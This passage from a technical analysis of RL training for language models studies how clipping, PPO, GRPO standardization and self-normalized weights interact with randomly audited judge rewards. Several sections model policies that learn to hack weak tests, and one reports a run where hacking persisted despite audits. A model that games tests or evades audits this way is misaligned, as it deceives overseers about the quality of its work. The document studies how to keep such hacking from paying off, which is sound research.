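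The first part is the truncated weight, which the agent applies to stored actions as usual. The second is nonzero only where w exceeds U. Since π = wμ, an average over the old policy with weight (w − U)₊ equals an average over the current policy with weight (w − U)₊/w, which is always below 1. Both parts therefore have bounded weights, and their sum is exactly the original gradient.

The second average depends on the values of actions the current policy would take, including ones missing from the stored data. Wang and colleagues estimate these values with a neural network. The exact identity is unbiased, but in practice the correction is only as accurate as the network's estimates. A very large U gives the ordinary importance-weighted gradient, with its high variance, and U = 0 makes the update depend entirely on the network.

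The same idea would work for capped audit rewards if the trainer had a prediction r̂ of the judge's score. Adding (r̂ − pC)₊ to every output, audited or not, gives an effective reward of min(r, pC) + (r̂ − pC)₊, which equals r when the prediction is right. But when r is above the ceiling pC, the policy would learn only from the prediction. If the ceiling is 0.5 and two outputs that truly score 0.6 and 1.0 are both predicted to score 0.9, each would have an effective reward of 0.9.

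### What PPO's clipping removes

Proximal policy optimization (PPO) clips for a different reason. It makes several updates from one batch, and the policy moves away from the one that generated the batch. Let ρ be the current probability of a token divided by its probability when the trainer collected the data, and let A now be the token's advantage. PPO maximizes the average of

min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A )

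where ε is often 0.2. If A is positive, the expression stops growing once ρ passes 1 + ε, so the token contributes no gradient beyond that point. If A is negative, the token stops contributing once ρ falls below 1 − ε. Tokens that have moved in the wrong direction keep their full gradient, however far they have gone. Su, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Closed-Loop Non-Asymptotic Convergence Analysis of PPO with Learned Critics and Clipping*, prove that the gradient of the clipped objective is the unclipped gradient with exactly these contributions missing, apart from samples that lie precisely on a boundary.

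At the first update from a new batch, every ratio should be 1. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) notes that clipping can therefore be on but have no effect. The ratios can differ from 1, however, when the old probabilities come from a separate inference engine. In Wu and Xu's measurements with 8-bit weights, 10.65% of sampled tokens had ratios more than 0.20 away from 1 before any learning. PPO would immediately drop those tokens whose advantage pushes the ratio further from 1.

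PPO's rule depends on the reward, because the sign of the advantage decides which tokens it drops. Scaling up the rewards also makes the ratio reach the limit sooner. In the group of four outputs from the first section, the true rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, and p = 0.1. Suppose each output is one token and each update changes its log-probability by 0.02 times its advantage, with ten updates per batch. Under a full audit, the correct output has an advantage of 0.75 and its log-probability rises by 0.15 in total, which keeps the ratio below 1.2. Under random audits, its advantage is 7.5 one time in ten and 0 otherwise. When the advantage is 7.5, the log-probability rises by 0.15 in each of the first two updates, the ratio passes 1.2, and PPO drops the output from the remaining eight. The average rise is therefore 0.03 under random audits, compared with 0.15 under a full audit.

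The log-probabilities of the wrong outputs fall by 0.05 under a full audit but by only 0.025 on average under random audits. This example ignores interactions between outputs, but it shows how clipping can undo the scaling even when the first update is unbiased.

Su and colleagues note that the total bias can be zero even when clipping drops samples. The bias is the average of the missing contributions, which are vectors and may cancel, for example when different prompts would have moved shared parameters in opposite directions.

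The bias from clipping has an upper limit. Let κ be the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the old and current policies, a measure of how far apart their token probabilities are. At most a fraction √(2κ)/ε of samples lose their gradient. The part of the expected gradient that clipping removes is no larger than √(2κ)(1 + 1/ε) times the product of the largest advantage and the largest score function, both in magnitude. With κ = 0.001 and ε = 0.2, at most about 22% of samples lose their gradient. If ε falls to 0.1 while κ stays the same, the limit on the removed part nearly doubles, so a tighter clip is not necessarily more cautious. The true bias may be much smaller than these limits. They measure bias relative to the unclipped objective, which is itself only an approximation once the policy has moved.

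Random rewards can be used to test whether the missing contributions cancel. If the reward is independent of the output, the true policy gradient is zero, so any steady drift must come from another part of the method. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) analyses a simplified policy under random rewards and finds that the lower clipping limit makes the policy's choices more varied, while the upper limit makes them less varied. The missing contributions can therefore cancel exactly, but they do not in general.

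*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) explains that the upper clipping limit restricts relative changes, so likely tokens can gain more probability before they reach it. With ε = 0.2, a token with probability 0.5 can rise to 0.6, but one with probability 0.01 can rise only to 0.012. Some researchers have used this bias toward likely tokens to explain why Qwen-Math models improved on a mathematics test after training on random rewards. Others suspect that the models had already seen the test problems, so these gains are weak evidence that clipping bias is useful.

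Several newer methods keep a reduced gradient for the tokens that PPO drops. *From log π to π* (Fu, Lin et al., 2026) compares these methods by the weight each puts on a token's score function, which is ρ without clipping. One of them, CISPO, limits the weight itself to between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. With ε = 0.2, the weights are as follows.

| Ratio and advantage | Unclipped | PPO | CISPO |
|---|---|---|---|
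| 1.5, positive | 1.5 | 0 | 1.2 |
| 1.5, negative | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| 0.5, positive | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| 0.5, negative | 0.5 | 0 | 0.8 |

CISPO's weight is closer than PPO's to the unclipped weight in the two cases where PPO drops the token, and further away in the other two. The last row is an exception when the ratio is below 0.4, because PPO's weight of zero is then closer to the unclipped weight than CISPO's 0.8. Fu and colleagues also warn that keeping a constant weight on tokens as they become less likely can destabilize training, and they propose weights that shrink gradually outside the clipping range.

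### The case for clipping

Clipping caps each sample's contribution at a fixed amount. This matters most for importance weights, whose variance can be infinite. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that its truncated weights have an average square of at most (1 + λ)², where λ sets the truncation limit, no matter how often extreme weights occur. Truncation also introduces a finite bias. The argument for clipping is weaker with random audits, because the trainer chooses p and the variance is always finite.

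Clipping is also the best compromise between bias and variance under one criterion. *Doubly robust off-policy evaluation with shrinkage* (2019) replaces each weight w with a weight v chosen to minimize the average of 2λ|v − w| + v². The first term is a worst-case allowance for bias, and the second limits the variance. For v below w, the derivative is 2v − 2λ, so the best choice is v = λ, or v = w if w is already smaller than λ. This gives the clipped weight, min(w, λ). The result depends on the pessimistic assumption that errors in different weights never cancel.

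The clipping limit determines how much bias the trainer accepts to reduce variance. As *Pessimistic Off-Policy Multi-Objective Optimization* (2023) points out, an infinite limit gives an unbiased estimate, while a limit of zero gives an estimate of zero for every policy. The best limit between these extremes depends on the amount of data.

To see this with capped audit rewards, suppose the trainer wants to estimate the gap of 0.4 between outputs that score 1.0 and outputs that score 0.6, with p = 0.1. An output's variance after the cap is min(r, pC)²(1 − p)/p. The mean squared error of the estimated gap is then:

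| Cap C | Average estimated gap | 20 outputs of each kind | 50 of each | 1,000 of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 0.385 | 0.250 | 0.165 |
| 8 | 0.2 | 0.490 | 0.220 | 0.049 |
| None | 0.4 | 0.612 | 0.245 | 0.012 |

The lowest cap does best with 20 outputs of each kind, the middle one with 50, and no cap with 1,000. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about clipping the log-ratio between the trained policy and a reference policy. It recommends raising the limit as sampling noise falls, because more samples do not reduce the bias. *Offline Policy Learning with Weight Clipping and Heaviside Composite Optimization* (2026) also chooses its limit by minimizing a bound on squared bias plus variance, and recalculates it for each policy.

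The table also shows a weakness of mean squared error as a guide. At C = 5 the two kinds of output have the same average capped reward, so the estimate contains no information about which is better, yet it has the lowest error in the smallest sample. An estimate that always equals zero would have an error of 0.16, lower than every entry for 20 or 50 outputs. For a policy update, the sign of the average estimate and its size relative to the noise matter more. As with pass/fail rewards, the cap shrinks each output's average and its noise by the same factor.

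PPO's clipping has stronger practical support. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) compared training methods with and without it. The clipped versions performed almost identically whether or not they used importance weights, while plain REINFORCE collapsed. This supports clipping to stop a policy from moving too far on old data, but not capping scaled rewards, which also acts on new data and can change which output the policy learns to prefer.

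## What dividing by a group's standard deviation does

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) is a popular method for training language models to reason. It starts from the centred advantage and divides it by s, the standard deviation of the rewards in the group. The result is the standardized advantage:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄) / s

If every reward in the group is the same, s is zero and the trainer sets all the advantages to zero.

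Unlike a cap or a logarithm, the group's standard deviation s is random, and all K outputs in the group share it. It also depends on the reward being divided, so when an audit multiplies a reward by 1/p, s grows too, and the division cancels most or all of the increase.

### Why the size of a scaled reward disappears

Suppose exactly one output in a group has a nonzero reward R, and R is positive. The group mean is R/K, so this output lies R(K − 1)/K above the mean and every other output lies R/K below it. The squared deviations add up to R²(K − 1)/K. Dividing by K − 1, as in the usual sample variance, gives s² = R²/K, so s = R/√K. The standardized advantage is therefore

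[ R(K − 1)/K ] / [ R/√K ] = (K − 1)/√K

for the output with the reward, and −1/√K for each of the others. R has cancelled. Some trainers divide by K in the variance instead, which changes the first value to √(K − 1), but R cancels in the same way.

In the group of four from the first section, the true rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. A full audit gives the correct output a standardized advantage of 1.5. With p = 0.1, the judge audits that output one time in ten. When it does, the output's scaled reward is 10 but its standardized advantage is still 1.5, so the average advantage is 0.15, a tenth of the full-audit value. With centred advantages, the average was 0.75 both under a full audit and with p = 0.1.

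Dividing by the standard deviation cancels the judge's score along with the factor 1/p. In the second section's example, the cautious coding style always scores 0.4, and the ambitious one scores 1 half the time and 0 otherwise. At a 1% audit rate, a group of eight rarely contains more than one audited output. When it contains exactly one and that output passes any tests, the output's advantage is 2.47, whether it scored 0.4 or 1. Half of the ambitious outputs fail every test, so a cautious output receives this advantage about twice as often. The expected update therefore favours the cautious style, although its average reward is lower.

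Li and colleagues prove that no standardized advantage in a group of K outputs can exceed (K − 1)/√K in absolute value. Let eᵢ be the deviation of output i from the group mean, and let s be the group's sample standard deviation. The deviations sum to zero, so eᵢ is minus the sum of the other K − 1 deviations. The squares of those other deviations sum to (K − 1)s² − eᵢ², and by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, eᵢ² is at most K − 1 times that sum. Rearranging gives |eᵢ| ≤ s(K − 1)/√K. The limit is 2.47 for a group of eight and 3.75 for a group of sixteen.

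Because of this limit, the advantages saturate as a penalty grows. As the reward of a single caught hack falls towards minus infinity, its advantage approaches −(K − 1)/√K, and the advantage of every other output in the group, including any hack the judge missed, approaches +1/√K.

### A group of four hacks and four failures

Li and colleagues consider a group of eight responses from Countdown-Code, with four hacks and four honest failures. The judge audits each hack independently with probability p = 0.28. As before, an uncaught hack receives a reward of 1.2, a caught hack −5.94 and an honest failure 0.2. If the judge catches one hack, the standardized advantages are −2.42 for that hack, +0.59 for each uncaught hack and +0.17 for each honest failure.

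They measure the overall push on hacks by adding up the hacks' advantages and dividing by K, and they call the result the advantage mass on hacks. The table gives it for each possible number of caught hacks.

| Hacks caught | Probability | Mass with centred advantages | Mass with standardized advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.269 | +0.25 | +0.468 |
| 1 | 0.418 | −0.20 | −0.083 |
| 2 | 0.244 | −0.64 | −0.212 |
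| 3 | 0.063 | −1.09 | −0.330 |
| 4 | 0.006 | −1.54 | −0.468 |
| Average | | −0.25 | +0.016 |

With centred advantages, a full audit gives −0.25, the same as the average under random audits, as the lemma in the first section implies. With standardized advantages, a full audit gives −0.468 and no audit gives +0.468. Random audits with the scaled correction average +0.016, so they remove nearly all the push towards hacking but do not create a push away from it. The centred column can average −0.25 because the masses in the lower rows are large enough to outweigh the 27% of cases in which the judge catches nothing, whereas standardization limits every entry to 0.468 in size.

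Lower audit rates make this worse, even though the penalty for a caught hack grows.

| Audit probability | Reward of a caught hack | Average mass, centred | Average mass, standardized |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.8 | −0.25 | −0.468 |
| 0.5 | −2.8 | −0.25 | −0.132 |
| 0.28 | −5.94 | −0.25 | +0.016 |
| 0.1 | −18.8 | −0.25 | +0.251 |
| 0.01 | −198.8 | −0.25 | +0.442 |
| No audits | | +0.25 | +0.468 |

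Li and colleagues prove that the standardized mass always approaches its unaudited value as p approaches zero. If the judge catches no hack, the rewards are the same as without audits. If it catches at least one, the mass in this group can change by at most 2 × 0.468. The average change is therefore at most 0.94 times the probability of catching at least one hack. At p = 0.01 that probability is 3.9%, so audits can lower the average mass by at most 0.037, whatever the penalty.

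The advantage mass shows which way the advantages push, but the change in the hacking rate also depends on the outputs' score functions and on the optimizer. In one training run that combined standardization with scaled corrections, hacking levelled off well above zero, as one would expect from this analysis.

Standardization makes the update less noisy here. The standard deviation of the mass over the audit draw is 0.28, compared with 0.40 for centred advantages. But the average also moves from −0.25 to almost zero, so the signal is very small relative to the remaining noise.

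### Which outputs the judge audits together

With standardized advantages, unlike centred ones, the expected update also depends on whether the judge audits whole groups or single outputs.

If the judge audits every hack in the group of eight, the hacks share one reward and the failures another. Standardization then preserves only which reward is higher, so any penalty that puts the hacks below the failures exactly reverses the advantages. Auditing the whole group with probability p gives an average mass of (1 − 2p) × 0.468. At p = 0.28 this is +0.206, which is further from the result of a full audit than the +0.016 that independent audits give. The average is negative only when p exceeds one half, whatever the penalty.

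Independent audits are not always better. Li and colleagues compare the two designs in a group of sixteen outputs, with eight hacks, two correct outputs and six honest failures. They set p = 0.4 and give each caught hack a fixed penalty. Hacks and correct outputs score 3.5 on the weak test, and failures score 0.5.

| Reward of a caught hack | Average mass, whole-group audits | Average mass, independent audits |
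|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.116 | +0.132 |
| −11.5 | +0.033 | −0.149 |

When audits catch only some of a group's hacks, each caught hack gets a large negative advantage, but its low reward also pulls down the group mean, which raises the advantages of the uncaught hacks. With a heavy penalty, the standard deviation s grows so much that these advantages shrink, and independent audits work better. Correlated errors can do more damage. Gupta (2026) shows that the expected update can point the opposite way when a group's rewards become correlated, even if nothing else about them changes.

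### Correcting the advantages instead of the rewards

The trainer can avoid saturation by applying the factor 1/p after standardizing. Li and colleagues analyse a method of this kind, which they credit to Sakib, Ahmed and Rahman. It audits all of a group's accepted outputs or none of them. Let A be an output's standardized advantage under the weak rewards and A′ its standardized advantage under a full audit. With m equal to 1 if the judge audits the group and 0 otherwise, the output receives

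A + m(A′ − A)/p

Since m/p averages to 1, the corrected value averages to A′. In the group of eight, a hack has A = 0.94 and A′ = −0.94. At p = 0.28, it receives +0.94 without an audit and −5.75 with one, which averages to −0.94. The trainer must not standardize these corrected values again, because that would restore the saturation.

This method gives an unbiased estimate of the update that a trainer would make with full audits and standardization, but that update may itself differ from the true policy gradient. The estimate is also noisy. In the group of eight, the mass has an average of −0.468 and a standard deviation of 1.5. With the same expected number of audits, independent audits with centred advantages have an average of −0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.40, so their signal-to-noise ratio is twice as high.

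### What remains in an infinitely large group

The bias in the group of eight comes partly from its small size. If half the outputs are still hacks, the average standardized mass at p = 0.28 falls from +0.016 with eight outputs to −0.063 with sixteen, and approaches −0.108 as the group keeps growing. In an infinitely large group, no single reward can affect s, which equals the true standard deviation σ of the scaled rewards for that prompt. The expected update for the prompt is then its true gradient divided by the constant σ, which changes the gradient's length but not its direction.

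The length matters because σ differs between prompts. In this example, random audits raise σ from 0.5 to 2.32 for the prompt with hacks. A prompt whose outputs are half correct and half honest failures keeps a σ of 0.5, because its audits change no rewards. Standardization therefore gives it 4.6 times as much weight as the prompt with hacks, where audits do correct rewards.

With a reward of 0 or 1 and full checking, σ depends only on the success rate q, and the reweighting has a simple form. The variance of the reward is q(1 − q), so in an infinitely large group the expected update for one prompt is

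∇q / √( q(1 − q) )

By the chain rule, this is the gradient of any function of q whose derivative is 1/√(q(1 − q)). The derivative of arcsin u is 1/√(1 − u²), and the derivative of √q is 1/(2√q), so

d/dq [ 2 arcsin √q ] = 2 · 1/√(1 − q) · 1/(2√q) = 1/√( q(1 − q) )

Training therefore maximizes the average of 2 arcsin √q over prompts instead of the average success rate. *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization* (2025) derives this objective, and *Prompts Live on an Arc* (2026) credits it to Davis and Recht. Raising a prompt's success rate from 1% to 2% increases the objective by 0.083, while raising it from 50% to 51% increases it by only 0.020. The function is steep at both ends, so a rise from 98% to 99% also increases the objective by 0.083.

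*Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) notes that this objective describes the infinite-group limit. In a finite group, the mean and standard deviation are noisy estimates, and a group whose outputs are all correct or all incorrect contributes nothing.

### The exact update for pass/fail rewards

Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, give the exact result for a finite group. Suppose k of the K outputs are correct. They divide by K in the variance, so s = √(k(K − k))/K. Each correct output has an advantage of (1 − k/K)/s and each wrong one has −(k/K)/s. Multiplying by the score functions and averaging over the group gives

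update = s · (average score function of the correct outputs − average score function of the wrong ones)

So the update has s as a factor, even though the advantage is divided by s. If the advantages were only centred, the factor would be s². The update is largest when the group is evenly split and zero when all its rewards are the same.

*GradAlign* (Yang, Du and colleagues, 2026) shows that the expected score function is ∇q/q for correct outputs and −∇q/(1 − q) for wrong ones, however many of each the group contains. The difference is ∇q/(q(1 − q)), so the expected update from every group that contains both kinds of output points along ∇q, and so does the average over groups. With pass/fail rewards and independent outputs, standardization therefore changes the length of a prompt's expected update but not its direction, for any group size of two or more.

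This result also applies to random audits when unaudited outputs get zero reward and every output has the same audit probability p. The scaled reward is then 0 or 1/p, and standardizing it gives the same values as standardizing a pass/fail reward with success rate pq. The table gives the factor that multiplies ∇q in the expected update.

| Success rate q | Centred, K = 8 | Standardized, infinite group | Standardized, K = 8 | Standardized, K = 8, p = 0.1 |
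|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.875 | 2.00 | 1.86 | 0.247 |
| 5% | 0.875 | 4.59 | 2.47 | 0.263 |
| 1% | 0.875 | 10.05 | 2.61 | 0.264 |

In an infinite group, a prompt with a 1% success rate has five times the weight of one with a 50% success rate. In a group of eight, the ratio falls to 1.4, and with random audits at p = 0.1 the weights are almost equal. This is because a group rarely contains more than one audited success at such rates, and a group with exactly one always produces the same advantages. Sparse audits therefore bring the objective back towards the plain success rate. They also make the update smaller, which a higher learning rate can offset.

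Unequal audit rates remove this protection. Suppose the judge audits suspicious-looking outputs at a rate of 0.1 and the rest at 0.01. A lone audited success gets the same advantage in either case, but a correct output that looks suspicious gets it ten times as often. Dividing the reward by the audit probability was meant to prevent this, but standardization undoes that correction.

Bay and Yearick also use recorded success rates on 215,608 mathematics problems to estimate how much reweighting to expect in practice. Standardization raises the share of the objective's gradient that comes from problems with extreme success rates from 13.9% to 24.7%. With groups of eight, all the answers would receive the same reward in 44% of groups, and those groups would contribute nothing to the gradient.

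### Graded rewards

The direction of the expected update can change when there are more than two possible rewards. Yang and colleagues give an example in which a policy chooses with equal probability between three outputs, whose rewards are 0, 1 and 3. For groups of two, standardization keeps only the sign of the difference between the rewards. The true gradient with respect to the three output scores is proportional to (−4, −1, 5), but the expected standardized update is proportional to (−1, 0, 1). The standardized update therefore doesn't lower the score of the middle output, even though that output's reward is below the average of 4/3. The angle between the two directions is about 11 degrees.

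The error can also change which output the policy learns to favour. Suppose the ambitious coding style passes all the tests 45% of the time and none of them the rest of the time. It still has a higher average reward than the cautious style, 0.45 compared with 0.4, but it loses 55% of direct comparisons with a cautious output. With groups of two, the expected update favours the cautious style even if the judge checks everything.

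*When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) studies rewards with a bonus for diverse answers and finds that the distortion from standardization can rise as well as fall as groups get larger, and has no closed formula. The paper calculates that standardization changes the mix of answers at which training settles by up to 0.19 of the policy's total probability. Trained models with nine billion parameters ended within 0.01 of the predicted values at group sizes of four and eight.

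### What the finite-group theorems establish

Two general theorems about this bias can seem to disagree. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) prove in *REINFORCE++* that the standardized advantage is biased for every finite group. They assume independent, normally distributed rewards and define bias as a difference between an output's expected standardized advantage and its true advantage. Their proof relies on the divisor's dependence on the output's own reward. In a group of eight, the expected squared divisor is 2.3 times as large when that reward is three standard deviations from the mean as when it equals the mean. The saturation limit leads to the same conclusion more quickly, because normally distributed advantages can be arbitrarily large and standardized ones cannot.

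This theorem is correct about advantages but is little help in judging whether the bias is harmful. Under its definition, a mere change of scale is bias, so even dividing by a known constant would usually qualify. The theorem also does not cover the gradient. With pass/fail rewards, the expected gradient for each prompt keeps its direction even though the advantages are biased in this sense.

For conversations with several turns, *SocialRL* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that the expected standardized update equals the true gradient divided by σ, plus an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/K. The result requires independent samples, a positive σ and rewards without extreme tails. It guarantees the right direction only as K goes to infinity, and it does not give the size of the error at any particular K.

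Random audits can make that error very large. *Power Reinforcement Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models with Super-Linear Advantage Shaping* (2026) gives an expansion in which the error of the sample standard deviation grows with the fourth moment of the rewards divided by the group size. Rare rewards of size 1/p have an enormous fourth moment. For pass/fail rewards, Bay and Yearick's approximation for the fraction of the infinite-group update that a finite group achieves is

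1 − 1/( 8Kq(1 − q) )

With full checking and q = 0.5, eleven outputs are enough to reach 95% accuracy. At a 1% audit rate, the success rate in the formula falls to pq = 0.005, and the same accuracy requires about 500 outputs. The 1/K theorem still holds, but groups of eight or sixteen are far too small for it to be informative.

Hu and colleagues propose dividing by the standard deviation of the whole batch, which often contains a thousand or more outputs. Every prompt then has the same divisor, and each reward has little effect on it. The divisor is still random when audits are rare. In a batch of 1,024 outputs with q = 0.5 and p = 0.01, the judge finds about five correct outputs, and the divisor varies by roughly a fifth from batch to batch.

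### The case for standardizing

Yang and colleagues' result supports a defence of standardization. If standardization only rescales the expected update for a prompt, it cannot make the policy prefer a worse output for that prompt. Scaling factors that differ between prompts change how much each prompt influences training, but Davis and Recht's analysis showed that this may matter little if the policy can eventually answer every prompt correctly.

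The different factors may even be useful. Ge, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Why GRPO Needs Normalization*, interpret 1/σ as a step size suited to each prompt. The safe step size depends on curvature, meaning how quickly the gradient changes as the parameters move. Where curvature is high, a long step can overshoot, and a standard choice is a step proportional to the inverse of the curvature. Ge and colleagues study a simplified policy with fixed features and one correct answer per prompt. They prove that the curvature throughout the region a single update can reach is at most

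(5/2) X² √( q(1 − q) )

where X is a bound on the size of the features. The inverse is proportional to 1/√(q(1 − q)), the factor that standardization applies. Prompts the policy nearly always solves or nearly always fails have low curvature and can take longer steps.

From this they derive a convergence guarantee for each method, which is an upper limit on the smallest squared gradient during training. Standardization multiplies this limit by 2.5 times the average of σ over prompts and training steps, which tightens the guarantee if that average is below 0.4. In one run with a seven-billion-parameter model, the multiplier ended at 0.47. Comparing upper limits does not prove that standardized training is faster. The proof also assumes exact gradients and no interaction between prompts. In Ge and colleagues' measurements, gradients from different prompts were nearly orthogonal at first but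 became more aligned during training.

Their experiments give the theory some support. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model on school mathematics problems, standardization scored about 3 percentage points higher than plain centring on the easy set and 7 points higher on the hard set after 300 steps. With a 7-billion-parameter model that could already solve most of its training problems, the final difference between the two methods was within the variation between random seeds.

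Ge and colleagues also describe a way to keep the adjusted steps without changing the objective. The trainer selects each prompt with probability proportional to its σ, then divides that prompt's gradient by σ. The two factors cancel, so the expected update points along the gradient of the average success rate. In practice σ is unknown, so they use a running estimate of it in the selection step.

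None of these experiments used random audits, which weaken the link between σ and curvature. With full checking, two prompts with success rates of 50% and 99% have σ of 0.5 and 0.1, so the nearly solved prompt gets a step five times as long, consistent with the theory. At a 1% audit rate, the standard deviations of the scaled rewards are 7.1 and 9.9, mostly because of the randomness of the audits, so the nearly solved prompt gets the shorter step.

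## What self-normalized weights do

GRPO divides rewards by their standard deviation, which depends on the rewards. Self-normalization instead divides by the sum of the weights in the sample. Under random audits, each output's weight is m/p, so the trainer divides the total of the scaled rewards by the sum of the m/p values, rather than by the number of outputs as in plain weighting. This keeps the judge's scores on their original scale. But the sum of the weights is random, and dividing by it can cause bias.

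### Importance sampling and its ratio version

Importance sampling uses the importance weights from the third section to estimate an average under one distribution from samples of another. Let f(y) now be any quantity of interest, such as a reward, and let μ be its average over the outputs of a policy π. If the samples come from ν, the weights are w = π/ν and the estimate is the average of w f. It is unbiased, because

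E[ w f ] = Σ ν(y) · ( π(y)/ν(y) ) · f(y) = Σ π(y) f(y) = μ

as long as ν can produce every output for which π(y) f(y) is not zero. Papini, Binaghi and colleagues (2018), in *Stochastic Variance-Reduced Policy Gradient*, use such weights to compare the gradients of the current policy and an older one on the same samples. The weights keep the comparison unbiased but add variance.

The self-normalized estimate is

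Σ wᵢ fᵢ / Σ wᵢ

Statisticians self-normalize the weights partly because they can often compute π only up to an unknown constant, which cancels in the ratio, as Owen (2025) explains in *Zero variance self-normalized importance sampling via estimating equations*. In the audit problem the trainer knows the weights exactly, so the only reason to divide by their sum is to reduce variance. Survey statisticians call the ratio the Hájek estimator, the counterpart of the Horvitz–Thompson estimator from the first section.

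After division by n, the numerator and denominator are unbiased, with means μ and 1, but their ratio is generally biased. If the numerator were always 1 and the denominator were 0.5 or 1.5 with equal probability, the ratio would be 2 or 0.67, with an average of 1.33. In practice the numerator varies too, and the direction of the bias depends on how the two vary together.

### Bias and variance to leading order

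Let W̄ be the average weight in the sample. Subtracting μ from the ratio gives an exact expression for the error:

estimate − μ = L / W̄, where L = (1/n) Σ wᵢ (fᵢ − μ)

L averages to zero, because w f averages to μ and w averages to 1. When W̄ is near 1, a Taylor expansion gives 1/W̄ ≈ 1 − (W̄ − 1). The average error is therefore

E[ L/W̄ ] ≈ −E[ L (W̄ − 1) ] = −(1/n) E[ w(f − μ)(w − 1) ] = −(1/n) E[ w²(f − μ) ]

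The second step holds because the samples are independent, which leaves only the terms that pair a sample with itself. The last step holds because w(f − μ) averages to zero. The bias is negative when samples with large weights tend to have above-average values, because drawing one of them raises the denominator along with the numerator.

To the same order, the variance of the estimate is the variance of L:

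(1/n) E[ w²(f − μ)² ]

*Additive Control Variates Dominate Self-Normalisation in Off-Policy Evaluation* (Jeunen, 2026) interprets self-normalizing as almost the same as using the true average μ as a baseline, without having to know μ. Subtracting μ from every reward, taking the plain weighted average, and adding μ back gives μ + L. The self-normalized estimate equals μ + L plus a remainder, L(1 − W̄)/W̄, which is of order 1/n and accounts for all of the bias.

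Suppose half of a policy's outputs look suspicious, and the judge audits these at a rate of 0.5 and the rest at 0.01. If 20% of the suspicious outputs and 80% of the rest are correct, the true success rate is 0.5. The two formulas give a bias of −14.7/n and a variance of 12.75/n.

| Outputs n | Bias | Standard error | Bias as a share of the standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | −0.057 | 0.223 | 26% |
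| 2,560 | −0.0057 | 0.071 | 8% |
| 25,600 | −0.0006 | 0.022 | 3% |

Each time n grows tenfold, the bias shrinks by a factor of ten but the standard error shrinks by a factor of only √10. In the mean squared error, the squared bias therefore falls like 1/n² and the variance like 1/n. Even with 256 outputs, the squared bias is only about 6% of the mean squared error, which is why statisticians often ignore the bias.

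### The effect on random audits

With a single audit rate p, every audited output has the same weight, 1/p, so the weights cancel and the self-normalized mean is the plain average of the audited rewards. If the judge audits k outputs, with k above zero, every set of k is equally likely, so this average is an unbiased estimate of the mean reward over all outputs.

The estimate is undefined when the judge audits nothing. If the trainer uses zero in that case, the average over all audit draws is the true batch mean multiplied by the probability of at least one audit,

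1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The same holds for the gradient estimate, in which each reward multiplies its score function. The expected update keeps its direction and shrinks by this factor. At p = 0.01, the factor is 0.92 for a batch of 256 outputs but only 0.077 for a group of eight. Self-normalizing within each group therefore gives prompts with different audit rates unequal weight. A group of eight audited at a rate of 0.5 has a factor of 0.996, so its prompt counts 13 times as much as one audited at 0.01. Normalizing over the whole batch instead avoids most of this imbalance.

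Unequal audit rates within a batch cause bias. Suppose a batch contains an item worth 1, which the judge audits with probability 0.5, and an item worth 0, which it audits independently with probability 0.1. The true mean is 0.5. If audited, the items have weights of 2 and 10, respectively.

| Audited | Probability | Plain weighted mean | Self-normalized mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.05 | 1 | 2/12 = 0.167 |
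| Only the item worth 1 | 0.45 | 1 | 1 |
| Only the item worth 0 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| Neither | 0.45 | 0 | Undefined |

The plain mean averages 0.05 + 0.45 = 0.5, as it should. Given at least one audit, the self-normalized mean averages

(0.05 × 0.167 + 0.45 × 1 + 0.05 × 0) / 0.55 = 0.833

An item that is alone in the audited sample determines the whole estimate, whatever its audit rate, because its weight cancels. The item worth 1 is alone nine times as often as the other item. The leading-order formula gives a bias with the right sign but far too large. Its bias of +1 would put the average estimate at 1.5, above any score in the batch.

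For any two rewards r₁ and r₂ in this example, the average is 0.833 r₁ + 0.167 r₂. The weights do not depend on the rewards, so the estimate is linear in them. Self-normalization therefore cannot flatten the difference between a reward of 0.4 and a perfect score, as a cap or a logarithm can. It changes only how much each output counts, giving more weight to those the judge audits more often.

In the earlier example with suspicious outputs, each half of a batch of 256 should carry 50% of the weight on average. With self-normalization, the suspicious half carries about 60%, so a correct output that looks suspicious counts about 1.5 times as much as one that does not. In a batch of 2,560, the excess falls from ten percentage points to about one. The square root in the second section produced a ratio of seven at the same audit rates, and a larger batch did not reduce it.

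### When self-normalization is more accurate

If every output has the same score, the self-normalized mean equals that score whenever there is at least one audit. The plain weighted mean multiplies the score by W̄, which can be far from 1. When scores are nearly equal, the self-normalized mean is still almost exact. For example, if the two items above are instead worth 1 and 0.9, the true mean is 0.95. Given at least one audit, the self-normalized mean averages 0.983, with a root-mean-square error of 0.05. The plain mean's error under the same condition is 1.74, because the estimate is 4.5 when the judge audits only the second item and 5.5 when it audits both.

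Swaminathan and Joachims (2015), in *The Self-Normalized Estimator for Counterfactual Learning*, point out that the self-normalized estimate always lies within the range of the observed scores, because it is a weighted average of them. They also point out that adding a constant to every score raises the estimate by exactly that constant. Plain weighting has neither property in a finite sample.

The benefit of self-normalization depends on how much of the noise comes from the weights. With pass/fail rewards and the same audit rate for every output, auditing adds variance to the mean reward in proportion to the batch's success rate q under plain weighting. Under self-normalization, the added variance is proportional to q(1 − q), to leading order. Self-normalization therefore cuts the added variance by about 90% when 90% of outputs are correct, but by only about 5% when 5% are correct.

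The improvement is usually much smaller for the policy gradient. In that case, f is the reward times the score function, so self-normalizing works like subtracting the average gradient from each output's contribution. The average gradient is typically much smaller than the individual contributions, so subtracting it changes little. Subtracting a baseline from the reward before multiplying by the score function is a more direct remedy.

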